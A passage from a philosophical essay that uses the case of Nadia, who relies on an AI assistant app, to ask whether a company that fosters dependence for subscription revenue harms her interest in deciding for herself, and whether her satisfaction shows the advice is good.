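Someone concerned with Nadia's interests would want to know why the app works as it does. Suppose the company considered asking users for their view before showing the assistant's, and found that this would keep them practised at judging for themselves without making their decisions much worse. It dropped the idea because users who depend on the app are more likely to renew their subscriptions. The company has then put its revenue ahead of her interest in deciding, as the adviser with the yearly fee did.

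A hedonist who values agency only as a means would see nothing wrong so far, since Nadia is happy. Others who hold the instrumental view would ask whether her happiness is good evidence that the advice is good, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that it isn't always. She could test the assistant by deciding alone for a few months and comparing the results. If she did badly, she would have a reason to go back to the assistant, but she might do badly only because she is out of practice. She couldn't learn from the trial how well she would now decide if she had never stopped deciding for herself.
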